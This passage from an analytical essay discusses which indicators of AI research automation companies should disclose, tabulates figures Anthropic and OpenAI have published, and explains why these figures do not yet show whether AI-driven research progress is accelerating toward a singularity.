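Most of the missing numbers exist only inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask for:

- the computing power that companies have used to train models since 2024, which would show how fast software efficiency is growing;
- research spending, divided among staff, experiments and the running of AI systems that do research;
- staff numbers, with researchers and engineers counted separately;
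- the share of technical advances that AI produces;
- randomised trials of how much a more capable model adds to researchers' productivity.

Companies do not appear to publish how much they spend on running AI for research. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If spending on running AI had averaged 5% of research spending over that period, it would have raised the growth of total research effort by more than a third and lowered the return to research from 1 to about 0.7. An average of 0.1% would have made almost no difference.

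Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring companies to report such indicators to governments and outside auditors. Ord would add generation times, especially for the main phase of training and later training by trial and error.

### What the companies have published

Anthropic and OpenAI have released several figures on research automation. The figure Li and colleagues cite for the running time of AI agents comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026).

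| Company | Measure | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August | Some of the work might not have happened without AI |
| Anthropic | Code added per engineer per day | 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Counts quantity, so it almost certainly overstates productivity |
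| Anthropic | Speed-up that AI achieves on a small training program | About 3-fold in May 2025, 52-fold in April 2026 | Every model starts from the same code |
| Anthropic | Success rate of AI on the most open-ended coding tasks | 76% in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier | Another AI judges what counts as success |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing devoted to AI coding | Grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026 | No public figure for the share itself |
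| OpenAI | Running time of AI agents | 3.1 agent workdays per human workday in mid-August 2026 | Measures time and not useful work |

Percentages like these can't grow exponentially for long. If Anthropic's share kept growing at its pace between March and August, it would pass 100% within about two months. The odds are a better guide, as in chess. They rose from 1:99 to 26:74 over the same period, doubling about once a month, and at that rate AI would be doing 90% of the work by early January 2027. The odds of success on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks doubled about every two months in the half-year to May. But success rates also depend on which tasks staff give AI. As staff come to trust AI more, they may give it harder tasks, which would hold the success rate down while AI improved.

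None of these figures is an estimate of r, which requires data on the growth of both software quality and research labour over the same period. Most of the figures concern labour alone, and it is uncertain how to convert agents' running time into human labour. If a day of an agent's running time is worth a tenth of a person's day, OpenAI's 3.1 agent workdays raise total labour by 31%; if it is worth half a day, they raise it by 155%. Li and colleagues make the same point about this figure, and add that OpenAI's report itself mentions growing computing power and continued human steering as complications.

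Anthropic's share has a similar problem. Anthropic says Claude made more than 800 software fixes in April 2026, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Such work can raise AI's share of the total without making the next model arrive sooner.

The training-program test comes closer to measuring research output, since a skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. But r depends on whether the next gain is harder to find than the last, and a test that always begins from the same code can't show that. Giving each model the code its predecessor had already improved would be more informative.

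The published figures contain even less about generation time. Anthropic describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours, a task that would normally have taken two to three days. Repairs like this prevent delays, but they don't shorten a planned three-month training run. Faster training code could, unless the company used the gain to train a larger model in the same time.

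The lengths of successive training runs, and the delay between the end of each run and the model's first use in research, would be more direct evidence. If these times stayed at several months while research sped up, progress could keep accelerating for a long time, but the cycle would not shrink as a singularity requires.
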